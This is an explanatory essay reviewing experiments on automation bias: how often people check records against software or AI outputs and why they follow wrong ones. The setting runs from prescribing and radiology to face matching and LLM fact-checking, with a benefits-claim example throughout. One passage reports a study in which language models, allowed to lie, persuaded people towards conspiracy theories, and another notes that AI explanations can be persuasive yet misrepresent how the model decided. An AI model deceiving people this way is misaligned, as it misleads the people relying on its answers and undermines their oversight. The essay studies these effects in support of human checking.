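A green light can also be wrong, and people who accept a wrong one make an omission error. In experiment 2, when 98% of green lights were correct, students checked almost none of them. When 93% were correct, they checked about 40%, a large increase in response to a few more missed faults. When a third task was added in experiment 4, that 40% fell to about 9%. Checks of green lights seem to be among the first things people drop when they get busy.

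In *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012) tracked the eyes of 65 engineering students in a flight simulation. The students had to steer, manage fuel and watch four engine gauges for malfunctions. Most had an alarm for these malfunctions, which missed between 1 and 5 of every 16. Students with the two most reliable alarms spent the smallest share of their time looking at the gauges. Those with the least reliable alarm looked at them as much as students with no alarm.

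Students caught 75% of the malfunctions that the least reliable alarm missed and 51% of those that the most reliable one missed. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is in the direction the calculation predicts. Weaker guarding need not mean more harm, because the most reliable alarm missed far fewer malfunctions. At those rates, about 1.3 of every 16 malfunctions would get past both the student and the least reliable alarm, compared with about 0.5 for the student and the most reliable one.

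The clearest evidence on software that fails to warn of a danger comes from prescribing. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribe for invented patients. Each patient came with a short history and a list of medicines to order, one of which was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios, the software correctly warned about the dangerous medicine. In others, it gave no warning about that medicine but warned about a safe one. In the rest, the students knew that the warnings were switched off.

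Students prescribed the dangerous medicine in 49% of scenarios without warnings, 8% with correct warnings and 78% with incorrect ones, so they did worse with faulty software than with none. A false warning led them to withhold a safe medicine 64% of the time.

The system included a standard drug handbook with the information the students needed to spot each error. The handbook covered medicines in general, so it was not part of the case record. But the students already had the patient's history on the screen, so they could complete the check by opening the right handbook page. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) went back to the logs to see who had opened it.

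| Situation | Students opened the handbook page for the medicine in question |
|---|---|
| Dangerous medicine, warnings switched off | 47% |
| Dangerous medicine, correct warning | 44% |
| Dangerous medicine, no warning although warnings were on | 15% |
| Safe medicine, false warning | 49% |

Students still looked when they received a warning, whether it was true or false, but when there was no warning about a dangerous medicine, the share who looked fell by about two-thirds. Part of that drop may have occurred because the same scenarios also contained a false warning about a different medicine, which could have drawn attention away from the dangerous one.

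Opening the handbook less often explains only part of the students' extra errors. In the scenarios that the logs cover, students missed the dangerous medicine 47% of the time with warnings switched off and 77% of the time when the software was on but failed to warn them. If they had opened the handbook as often in the second case as in the first, and otherwise erred at the same rates, they would still have missed it about 65% of the time. Much of the remaining gap comes from students who never opened the handbook. With warnings off, 43% of them avoided the error anyway, presumably because they knew the medicine or thought about the patient, compared with only 17% when the software failed to warn them. So students seem to have relied on the software in place of some of their own thinking, as well as some of their reading.

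Students were about as likely to open the relevant handbook page when a scenario listed eight medicines as when it listed three, and they made no more errors. Among students who opened the handbook at all, the share of time they spent reading it fell from 34% to 20% in the longer scenarios. Because those scenarios took about twice as long, these students read for roughly a minute in either case, but in the longer scenarios that minute was spread over many more medicines.

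These students also had no other tasks to juggle, unlike those in the chemical plant. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of earlier research, had already found that automation bias also occurs when people have a single task, especially diagnosis, if the output is hard to verify. The review linked the bias to mental load. But a further analysis of the prescribing experiment found that students who missed the dangerous medicine had experienced a lower mental load than those who caught it, so they seem more likely to have been saving effort than to have been overwhelmed.

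### Telling people to look

Not all people check when told to. The medical students were told that the warnings were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check with the handbook. Eleven of the 120 never opened the handbook in any of the six scenarios analysed.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) compared different instructions in a hiring task. Its 93 participants, mostly psychology students, used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for a job as head of marketing, then five of ten for a job running a psychosocial centre. They had up to ten minutes for each choice. The dashboard's overview page showed ratings for all the applicants. Clicking on an applicant opened a page about that person's education, work history and personality. Further clicks led to more detail and charts. The transcript of the applicant's conversation with a chatbot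 was one level deeper.

Kupfer and colleagues planted three errors in each set of ratings. Two applicants had high ratings although they lacked an essential requirement, and one had a low rating because the software did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by clicking through from the overview to the applicants' own pages.

One group of participants received only a description of the dashboard. A second group also read that similar systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. A third group instead read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later have to answer questions about their reasons.

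The warning about errors led participants to look at some parts of the record more. In the marketing task, participants who received it opened about 15 of the more detailed applicant pages, compared with 8 in the group without extra instructions. In the other task, they opened about twice as many transcripts and spent 32 seconds on them instead of 15. Most other measures showed no significant difference. The number of main applicant pages they opened barely changed, and according to the published figures, they spent about half as long on those pages in the marketing task (121 seconds against 234). Unless those figures contain a misprint, they contradict the paper's statement that every measure leaned towards more checking.

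The warning did not improve their choices. Out of five suitable applicants, the warned group picked an average of 4.39 in each task, and the group without extra instructions picked 4.10 and 4.46. Neither difference was significant. But warned participants put in more effort and rated their own decisions more highly, at 4.26 on a five-point scale compared with 3.72.

Telling people that they were responsible had no significant effect on how much they looked at the record or how well they chose, even though they reported feeling more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in experiments may already expect someone to evaluate them, so the instruction would add little. An officer who has worked alone through the same queue for years might react differently to it.

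The experiment also varied the ratings. Half of the participants saw a single percentage matching score for each applicant, and the rest saw three ratings out of five, for education, abilities and personality. Participants who saw the single score spent less time on the overview (106 seconds versus 181 in the marketing task, and 63 versus 106 in the other task). They looked at the applicants' pages just as much and chose just as well.

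Kupfer and colleagues nonetheless advise organisations to show data in less aggregated form to reduce automation bias and improve decisions. Their results don't support that advice. The only difference they found was that three ratings took longer to read than one. One could as easily argue for the single score, since it saved about a minute without measurably worse decisions. The experiment doesn't show that the format is irrelevant either. The task was easy enough that every group averaged more than four suitable applicants out of five, which left little room for one display to outperform another.

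Across all participants, those who spent more time on the applicants' pages, or opened more of them, chose better, with correlations mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. But this may be because more conscientious or more interested participants did both. The warning was the part of the experiment that could show cause and effect, and it increased some kinds of looking without improving the choices.

People may check a system more after experiencing its errors than after being warned about them. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier process-control experiments in which people who had encountered a system's failures in training checked it more afterwards, and suggest planting errors in systems in use and pointing them out to anyone who overlooks them. This raises the chance of error that people expect and makes missing one slightly embarrassing. An agency that tried this with benefit claims would need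 to intercept the planted errors before they stopped anyone's payment.

### Professionals at work

Most of this evidence comes from students doing invented tasks. Studies of working professionals usually report how much time they spend checking or what they think of a tool, and seldom how often they open the record behind a particular output. Mozannar and colleagues, for example, found that 21 programmers spent an average of 22% of their sessions thinking about and verifying code an AI had suggested. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, clinicians who tried a tool that links each sentence of a medical summary to its source said they would check selectively. Click rates on links in AI-written answers can be low. In one version of the display tested in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people clicked in about 12% of trials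 when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong.

Whether people check the AI against the record also varies by workplace. In a field study of three radiology departments by Lebovitz and colleagues, radiologists in one department investigated the AI's recommendations and compared them with their own reading of the images. Radiologists in the other two departments did not, and they left the AI's input out of their final decisions. Investigating took considerable effort from people who were already stretched.

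In one study, professionals looked at the record when the work was their own. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten biologists who study how cells are arranged in tissue. Each analyzed their own data with Claude Science, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs analyses on request. The tissue images were the record, and the agent's measurements and plots were the output. All ten inspected images to assess the agent's work. Being observed may have encouraged them to check, but they also had a stake that a benefits officer lacks, since any error would end up in their own research.

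The difficulty of getting a usable view held the biologists back. The agent produced 75 plots and other visualisations across the ten sessions, none of them interactive, and four of the biologists left it a total of 17 times to open their data in an image viewer they already knew. One had asked the agent to check where it had drawn the boundaries between cells, and received fixed plots of suspicious cells instead of a view of the tissue. This biologist got a working view 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. If an error takes an hour to repair, a 24-minute check is worth making only when the chance of an error is above 40%.

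## Why do people follow a wrong output after looking at the record?

Suppose the officer handling Maria Lind's claim opens the file, scrolls as far as the manager's letter, and suspends her payment anyway. The officer may have skimmed the letter without noticing that it explained the March money. Or the officer may have understood the letter and decided that the software was more likely to be right. The score of 87 might also have made an honest letter look like an excuse. The agency can't tell from its log which of these happened, but psychologists in Berlin designed an experiment that can distinguish between some of these explanations.

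### Hidden gauges on a simulated spacecraft

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, put 88 engineering students in charge of a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. The system kept oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide and other conditions within range automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. A red alarm then came on and a software aid named the fault. If the student confirmed the diagnosis, the aid carried out the repair.

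The tank levels, flow rates and history graphs that could confirm or refute the diagnosis were hidden until a student clicked on them, and each click displayed one item for ten seconds. The computer logged every click, so the researchers knew which readings each student had opened before deciding. Students also had to note the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

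The students practised diagnosing faults by hand for about four hours and passed a test before they got the aid. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check it. The aid gave five or twenty correct diagnoses in a row, then named the wrong fault at the end of the session.

Eleven of the 88 students followed the AI's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings needed to refute it. The other five had opened them all and still confirmed the diagnosis.

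*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports those results again, along with another experiment in which 56 students used the same simulation. Fourteen worked without an aid, and the other 42 had one of three versions of it, which differed in how much of the repair they left to the student. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students followed it, with no significant difference between the versions, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed.

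Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. The readings were therefore clear enough for people with this training, and the wrong diagnosis must have misled most of the others.

The size of the effect varies a great deal, even within this one simulation. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 74% of 23 students followed a wrong diagnosis, and about a fifth of those had opened everything they needed. In another early experiment that Manzey and colleagues cite, only 21% followed one. These percentages can't be assumed to hold in an office, but each of the three experiments described here included some people who opened all the evidence and still got it wrong.

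### Asking people what they had just seen

In the 88-student experiment, the program stopped as soon as a student confirmed or rejected the final diagnosis, and the researchers asked which fault the aid had named, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical readings compared with one another. If a student had opened every reading but could not say what they showed, the researchers concluded that the student had looked without taking them in. A student who could describe the contradiction but had confirmed the diagnosis anyway had knowingly discounted it.

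Four of the five students who followed the aid after opening everything could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two of the readings compared. The fifth described the contradiction accurately but could not give a clear reason for following the aid. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, all but four could recall every reading they had checked.

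The timing of the clicks in the 56-student experiment suggests the same thing. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who followed it spent no longer than usual. Someone who noticed a contradiction would probably pause over it, even if they then sided with the aid. Most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis therefore seem to have clicked through the gauges, as their training required, without paying attention to the readings.

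The behaviour is hard to classify as either weak or strong automation bias, because the students consulted the evidence but did not attend to it. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. The effect also happens without automation. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes a study in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for small lung growths. The experimenters had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average growth, into the last scan. About 83% of the radiologists missed it.

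Still, the four-to-one split comes from only five students, and they may have misremembered what they saw. The three who reported a normal nitrogen flow may never have taken in the number, may have misread it because they expected it to be normal, or may have read it correctly and then remembered it as normal because that fit the diagnosis they had just confirmed. The comparison with the 77 successful students is less informative than it seems, because anyone who had spotted a contradiction had a good reason to remember it.

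### Having met a failure before

Half of the 88 students had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of their session. Of these, 4.5% followed the wrong diagnosis it gave at the end, compared with 20.4% of the other students. If the earlier failure had made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

| | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Followed it after 20 correct ones |
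|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

In the longer sessions, students who had experienced a failure of the aid opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they did not check less as their trust recovered. Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that direct experience of failures may be an effective remedy.

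The table gives some reason to doubt that the remedy lasts long. Almost all of the difference comes from the short sessions, in which the failure had occurred only five diagnoses earlier. After twenty correct diagnoses, three students without an earlier failure and two with one followed the wrong diagnosis, which is no real difference. The groups are too small to show whether the protection fades, but an agency should not assume that one bad experience in training will keep its officers alert for a year.

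People also learn a narrow lesson from an aid's failures. Bahner and colleagues trained some students with an aid that twice failed to raise an alarm, and told the others only that failures might happen. When the aid later failed to raise another alarm, 80% of the students who had only been told about failures missed the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, both groups were about equally likely to follow it. The missed alarms had taught students to check the gauges when no alarm sounded, but not to question a diagnosis.

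The reverse also held in an earlier study that Bahner and colleagues describe. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they looked at the gauges no more often when there was no alarm. If benefits officers learn the same way, showing them a few wrongly flagged claims will make them check high scores but leave them just as likely to approve low-scoring claims without checking.

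### Two faces and a label

The students in Berlin had to click to see each reading, but in other tasks the whole record stays on the screen, so people can hardly avoid looking at it. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments of this kind with adults in the UK. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They judged 84 pairs alone, then another 84 with a computer's answer, "same" or "different", shown in text. They were told to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong.

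A real face-recognition network had classified all 168 pairs correctly, so the experimenters created mistakes by reversing some of its answers. In four of the experiments, they chose the pairs on which the network had been closest to giving the opposite answer. In the last one, they chose either the pairs people find easiest or those they find hardest. The table leaves out two experiments that tested less accurate systems.

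| System | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 2 pairs of 84, gives an answer only | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Wrong on 2 pairs of 84, also gives a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Wrong on 8 of the easiest pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong on 8 of the hardest pairs | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

People always did better with the computer's answers than without them, but always worse than the computer alone. Most of the shortfall came from rejecting correct answers. In the first row, the average participant got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong, while the computer got only two wrong, so the participant must have overruled a correct answer in at least 12 of those 14 mistakes.

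Participants also adopted some of the system's mistakes. In the first experiment, when the system was wrong about a pair of photographs, participants' accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points if the photographs showed the same person and by 15 if they showed different people.

The experiment with easy pairs is the most telling. At least 89% of people judge these pairs correctly on their own, so Carragher and Hancock expected participants to spot the computer's mistakes and outperform it, but they did not. Accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the computer's answer was wrong, though by less than it did on the hard ones. Participants could see both faces throughout and did not have to open a gauge or find a page to check the computer's answer.

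Even an ideal reader follows some wrong outputs, so an uncorrected mistake isn't always a sign of bias. If a system is right 90.5% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the participant's, the participant should overrule it only when the faces alone make them more than 90.5% sure it is wrong. The participants only clicked "same" or "different", so we can't tell how sure they were. But most people would probably be very sure about a pair that nearly everyone gets right.

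### Mammograms and wounds

The most widely cited medical experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides the patient's next steps. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

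| Experience | Wrong ratings when the suggestion was correct | Wrong ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% |
| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. There were only five of them, however, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) shows, compared with 11 in each of the other groups. (RSNA is the radiologists' society that publishes the journal.)

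*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review, calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against applying its figures to practice because the system was simulated. The comparison also combines two effects, since correct suggestions may have raised accuracy while wrong ones lowered it. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the study did not measure how often the same radiologists would rate the 12 mammograms correctly without one.

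The results look different if one adds up all the decisions. If the rates in the table held across the main set of 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists rated 62% correctly, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. Copying every suggestion would have given 70%. The less experienced radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions, yet would have scored higher by following all of them, because they also rejected about a fifth of the correct ones. (This counts every mistake equally, which a patient with a missed cancer would not.)

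The wound experiment has a bigger problem with its baseline. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024), 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany judged from photographs of chronic wounds whether moisture had softened the skin around the edge. They judged six photographs without a recommendation and six with one beside the image. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and the participants did not know they could be.

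Participants with certified training in wound care agreed with 29% of the system's wrong recommendations, and those without it agreed with 46%. People who were better at judging the first six photographs agreed with fewer wrong recommendations, while those who thought the system was more useful agreed with more.

But the question had only two definite answers, so someone who ignored the recommendations and guessed would agree with half of the wrong ones. The untrained participants' 46% is close to that. Some of them may have followed the software, and others may have made the same mistake on their own. Kücking and colleagues recommend training in diagnosis, which seems sensible either way, but we can't tell from their figures how much of the error the software caused.

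### Newer experiments with better comparisons

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers assess 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The false marks must have changed the inexperienced readers' judgements, though the study had only a handful of readers at each level.

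Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented breast cases, which ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote and two radiologists checked. The residents read a written description of the findings, without images, followed by an estimated risk of cancer and a short interpretation. For each case, half of the residents saw a correct estimate and half saw a wrong one, so differences between the cases can't explain the results.

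Residents in their first three years chose the correct next step 77.3% of the time with correct estimates and 45.3% of the time with wrong ones. In malignant cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did almost as well with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with correct ones (90.7%).

The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. For the advanced group, the median was 5 for correct estimates and 1 for wrong ones, so they usually recognised the mistakes. For the early-stage group, the medians were 4 and 3, so they had some suspicion of the wrong estimates, but often not enough to act on it. That looks more like doubt about their own judgement than failure to take in the description.

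The record in this experiment was text that already named the important findings, which may have made contradictions easier to notice than in an image. The advanced residents also differed from the others in more than their rotation, so we can't tell from the study which part of their training protected them.

### Following people's eyes

Eye-tracking can show whether people look at the record when it is always in view. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, recorded the gaze of 56 medical students and doctors as they judged whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each of the 24 X-rays appeared with a recommendation, and 6 of the recommendations were wrong. Half of the participants could also open a card that suggested where to look. The figures here come from the other half, who had only the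 X-ray and the recommendation.

When the recommendation was wrong, these participants looked at the X-ray for 4.3 seconds on average and moved their eyes between it and the recommendation about six times. Participants overall looked longer and switched more often for wrong recommendations than for correct ones. Yet those without the card rejected only 51.2% of the wrong recommendations.

Zooming in did not guarantee a good decision either. The published shares imply that participants without the card still accepted the recommendation about 40% of the time when they enlarged or closely inspected an image that contradicted it, compared with a little over half of the time when they did not.

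The extra looking suggests that people often sensed a problem. But the wrong recommendations always appeared with the same six X-rays, so people may have looked more because those images were harder, although the analysis allowed for a rough rating of difficulty. Han and colleagues also caution that where people look does not show what they understood.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), dermatologists' eyes came to rest on an average of 19.6 points in a picture when their diagnosis differed from the software's, and 14.2 when it matched. This resembles the slower reading of the successful students in Berlin. Noticing a conflict may make people look harder, or they may notice it because they are already looking harder.

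AI support also changes which parts of the record people look at. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists who read mammograms with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. They also detected cancer more accurately, so directing their attention helped on the whole, but it would presumably help less with a cancer in an area the AI had not marked.

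### Telling the explanations apart

Apart from failing to take in what they read, people may follow a wrong output that the record contradicts for three commonly cited reasons. One is anchoring, in which a number or label pulls a person's judgement towards it even when they have good reason to disregard it. An officer might start from Lind's 87, read the letter, and come down to 70 when the letter justifies 20. Another is selective search, in which people treat the output as a theory, look for material that fits it, and read ambiguous material as support. People may also reasonably defer to the software because they know it is usually better than they are.

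These explanations make different predictions, which an experiment could test.

| Explanation | Does the person open the contradicting evidence? | Can the person report it? | What happens if the person learns that the output is random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking without taking in | Yes | No | Errors fall, since there is a reason to read properly |
| Selective search | Often only part of it | Mostly the parts that fit the output | Errors fall, but the output may still steer the search |
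| Anchoring | Yes | Yes, but gives it too little weight | Errors continue |
| Reasonable deference | Yes | Yes, and knows that it counts against the output | Errors caused by deferring stop |

The life-support experiments fit the first two rows best. In the 88-student experiment, most of the students who followed the final wrong diagnosis either left some readings unopened or could not say what the readings had shown. The three who remembered a normal nitrogen flow may have seen what the diagnosis led them to expect, which is close to selective search. Only one student could have been anchoring or deferring. But these students had clear readings and thorough training. A radiologist looking at a faint shadow has much less certain evidence, so anchoring and deference could have more influence there.

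Experienced people are less likely to follow a wrong output, but every explanation predicts this, so the finding does not show which one is correct. Novices have more reason to defer to the AI, are less sure of their own judgement and so more easily anchored by the output, and are less able to recognise what contradicts it.

Reasonable deference poorly describes how people behave on average. Participants using a face-matching system that was right 97.6% of the time each rejected at least 12 of its correct answers, though someone deferring sensibly would almost never have overruled it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants also overrode about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. They therefore relied on its advice appropriately in about 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had accepted all of it. More detailed displays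 led people to accept more of the correct advice but did not detectably help them reject the wrong advice.

People may still have good reasons to defer in some cases, especially hard ones. In the face-matching experiments, the computer's correct answers helped people most on the pairs they found hardest.

Anchoring is the hardest explanation to establish. Carragher and Hancock describe an earlier experiment in which a made-up system labelled 12 pairs of faces, half of them correctly. People's similarity ratings moved towards the label whether it was right or wrong. This looks like anchoring, but nobody had told the participants how unreliable the labels were, so they may have chosen to rely on them because they believed they were accurate.

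A proper test needs people who know that the output is nearly worthless. One of the five face-matching experiments came close, with a system whose labels participants knew were right only 55% of the time. Their overall accuracy did not change, and the authors suggest that participants may have given the labels little weight. But average accuracy can't show whether they did. Under the standard signal-detection model, someone who would be right on 76% of pairs alone could lean towards the labels enough to get 88% of the correctly labelled pairs right but only 58% of the wrongly labelled ones. Their average would be about 75%, almost the same as without the labels. Comparing accuracy on the two kinds of pair would show whether the labels influenced participants' answers.

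Another test of anchoring is to show one group the output before the record, and another group the output only after they have read the record and committed to a judgement. If the first group stays closer to a wrong output even though both groups can report the evidence equally well, the output has probably changed how much weight the first group gives the evidence.

A simpler version of the Berlin questionnaire could help an agency learn why an officer followed a wrong output. Soon after the officer suspends Lind's payment, a supervisor could close the file and ask what the manager's letter said about the March money. An officer who can't answer hasn't taken the letter in, and might benefit from a lighter caseload or from seeing the letter beside the payroll entry. An officer who answers correctly but explains that the software is usually right needs to know how often it is wrong about claims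 with a letter like this one, which rereading the letter won't show.

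## Is the source material a better safeguard than the AI's explanation?

The software that gave Maria Lind a score of 87 could also explain the score. A language model might write that she has probably hidden some income, because the bakery paid her after the date she says she left and people rarely keep getting paid by a job they have left. The reasoning is sensible, but it leaves out the manager's letter.

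The explanation comes from the system the officer is supposed to be checking, so it will probably leave out whatever the system missed. The bakery's manager wrote the letter without knowing anything about the score, so the letter can contradict the score.

An explanation helps people catch errors only if it tends to look worse when the answer is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found little sign of this. They had 308 adults in the US rate, from 1 to 7, how well an AI justified its answers to factual questions. Answers with an explanation averaged 5.52 when right and 5.51 when wrong. When the AI listed links to sources instead, ratings were lower overall, but they fell from an average of 4.45 for right answers to 3.90 for wrong ones.

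Newer models can also argue well for false conclusions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. The models were allowed to lie, and could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the AI as more informative. Benefits software presumably has no such instructions, but a model that has misread a file can argue just as fluently for its mistake.

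People may also assume that an explanation describes how the system reached its answer. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 16 participants took ChatGPT's explanations that way, at least in part. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model decided. For example, the explanation might give the March wages as the reason for Lind's higher score when her postcode actually raised it.

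### Evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave people both explanations and evidence and observed which they used. Each of the 208 participants assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as that a windmill could spin until it fell apart and never generate the energy that went into building it. An AI labelled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants could click boxes on the same screen to open two documents that the AI had worked from.

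The participants formed three groups of about 70. The first read the AI's reasons for its verdict. The second read the AI's reasons for being more or less certain, such as a conflict between the two documents. The third read only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. Everyone had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

| Explanation | Used correct predictions | Used incorrect predictions | Opened both documents for every claim |
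|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| All participants | 73% | 36% | 64% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used either correct or incorrect predictions. Warren and colleagues had expected the reasons for certainty to help people spot bad verdicts, but some participants found these reasons contradictory and confusing.

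Participants who got an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence, so the explanation seems to have replaced some of the reading. Reading less did no measurable harm, perhaps because the explanations quoted the documents and so passed on some of the evidence. But each participant saw only four wrong verdicts, and the study could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points between the groups.

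The study's main limitation is that all three groups had the evidence. Without a group that saw only the AI's verdict, we can't tell whether people would have used more than 36% of the wrong predictions if they had lacked the documents. Participants may have rejected some of the four wrong verdicts because they already knew something about the subject, which they said had informed 20% of their decisions, or because the verdicts happened to look implausible. The experiment therefore doesn't test Warren and colleagues' claim that access to evidence enabled people to evaluate the AI's output successfully, though the claim may be true.

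The choice they offered also makes the 36% hard to interpret. Someone who chooses more research over a wrong prediction may not know it is wrong, and someone who does the same with a correct prediction loses time but makes no mistake. The figures therefore measure willingness to use the AI and are weak evidence of how accurately people judged the claims. Warren and colleagues originally asked people whether each claim was true or false. In early sessions, people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to make them pay attention to it.

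### Passages, explanations or both

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested what source material adds by withholding it from some of its 80 participants, who were split into five groups of 16. Each participant judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check against Wikipedia. GPT-3.5, a ChatGPT model at the time, wrote the explanations, which gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The source material was the ten Wikipedia passages that GPT-3.5 had worked from.

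| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when the AI's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| AI arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People who saw only the AI's explanation took 1.0 minute per claim, compared with 2.5 minutes for people who saw only the passages. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, at 74% and 73%, but they made different mistakes. When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did much worse than people who had neither the explanation nor the passages.

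The group with both the passages and the explanation is the closest to an officer who sees the record beside the output. Comparing it with the explanation-only group shows what the record added. Accuracy on the AI's mistakes rose from 35% to 43%, with no loss when the AI was right. That is encouraging, but it still falls short of the 49% that people managed unaided. Each person also saw only four or five wrong explanations, and a gap this size could easily be chance. (The paper's introduction says that showing both significantly reduced over-reliance, but its own test gives a p-value of 0.15.)

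On the claims that the AI got wrong, people who had both the passages and the explanation were 43% accurate, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages. The explanation may therefore have reduced the benefit of the passages, although these groups are just as small.

People who had both the source passages and the AI's explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, so the explanation did not save them any reading time. But the ten passages averaged 188 words each, and reading them all in that time would mean reading almost 700 words a minute. Participants must have skimmed, probably with the help of the keywords the researchers had highlighted.

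The passages were also an imperfect check on the AI, because it had been given the same ones. For nearly a fifth of the claims, the passages lacked some of the necessary evidence. GPT-3.5 was right less often on those claims (68%, against 80% on the rest), and people shown the passages did worse on them too. A benefits officer would have the same problem if software chose which pages of Lind's file to score and showed the officer only those pages.

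Asking the AI to argue both sides reduced over-reliance, but it also made people less accurate when the single explanation would have been right, because GPT-3.5 could often make a convincing case for the wrong side. For example, the argument for the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins only repeated the claim, and some people believed it.

### Which is better depends on how often the AI is wrong

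Current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these than GPT-3.5 did. If people's accuracy in each column of the table stayed the same, people would make better decisions overall with explanations alone than with passages alone once the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, people would be 84% accurate with explanations and 78% accurate with passages.

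People would still do worse with explanations whenever the AI was wrong. Such an AI would get 50 of 1,000 claims wrong. People with passages would judge 27 of those 50 correctly, and people with explanations about 18. An agency that looks only at total accuracy would therefore come to prefer explanations as its software improved. But Lind, whose score is wrong, would be better off with an officer who had the documents.

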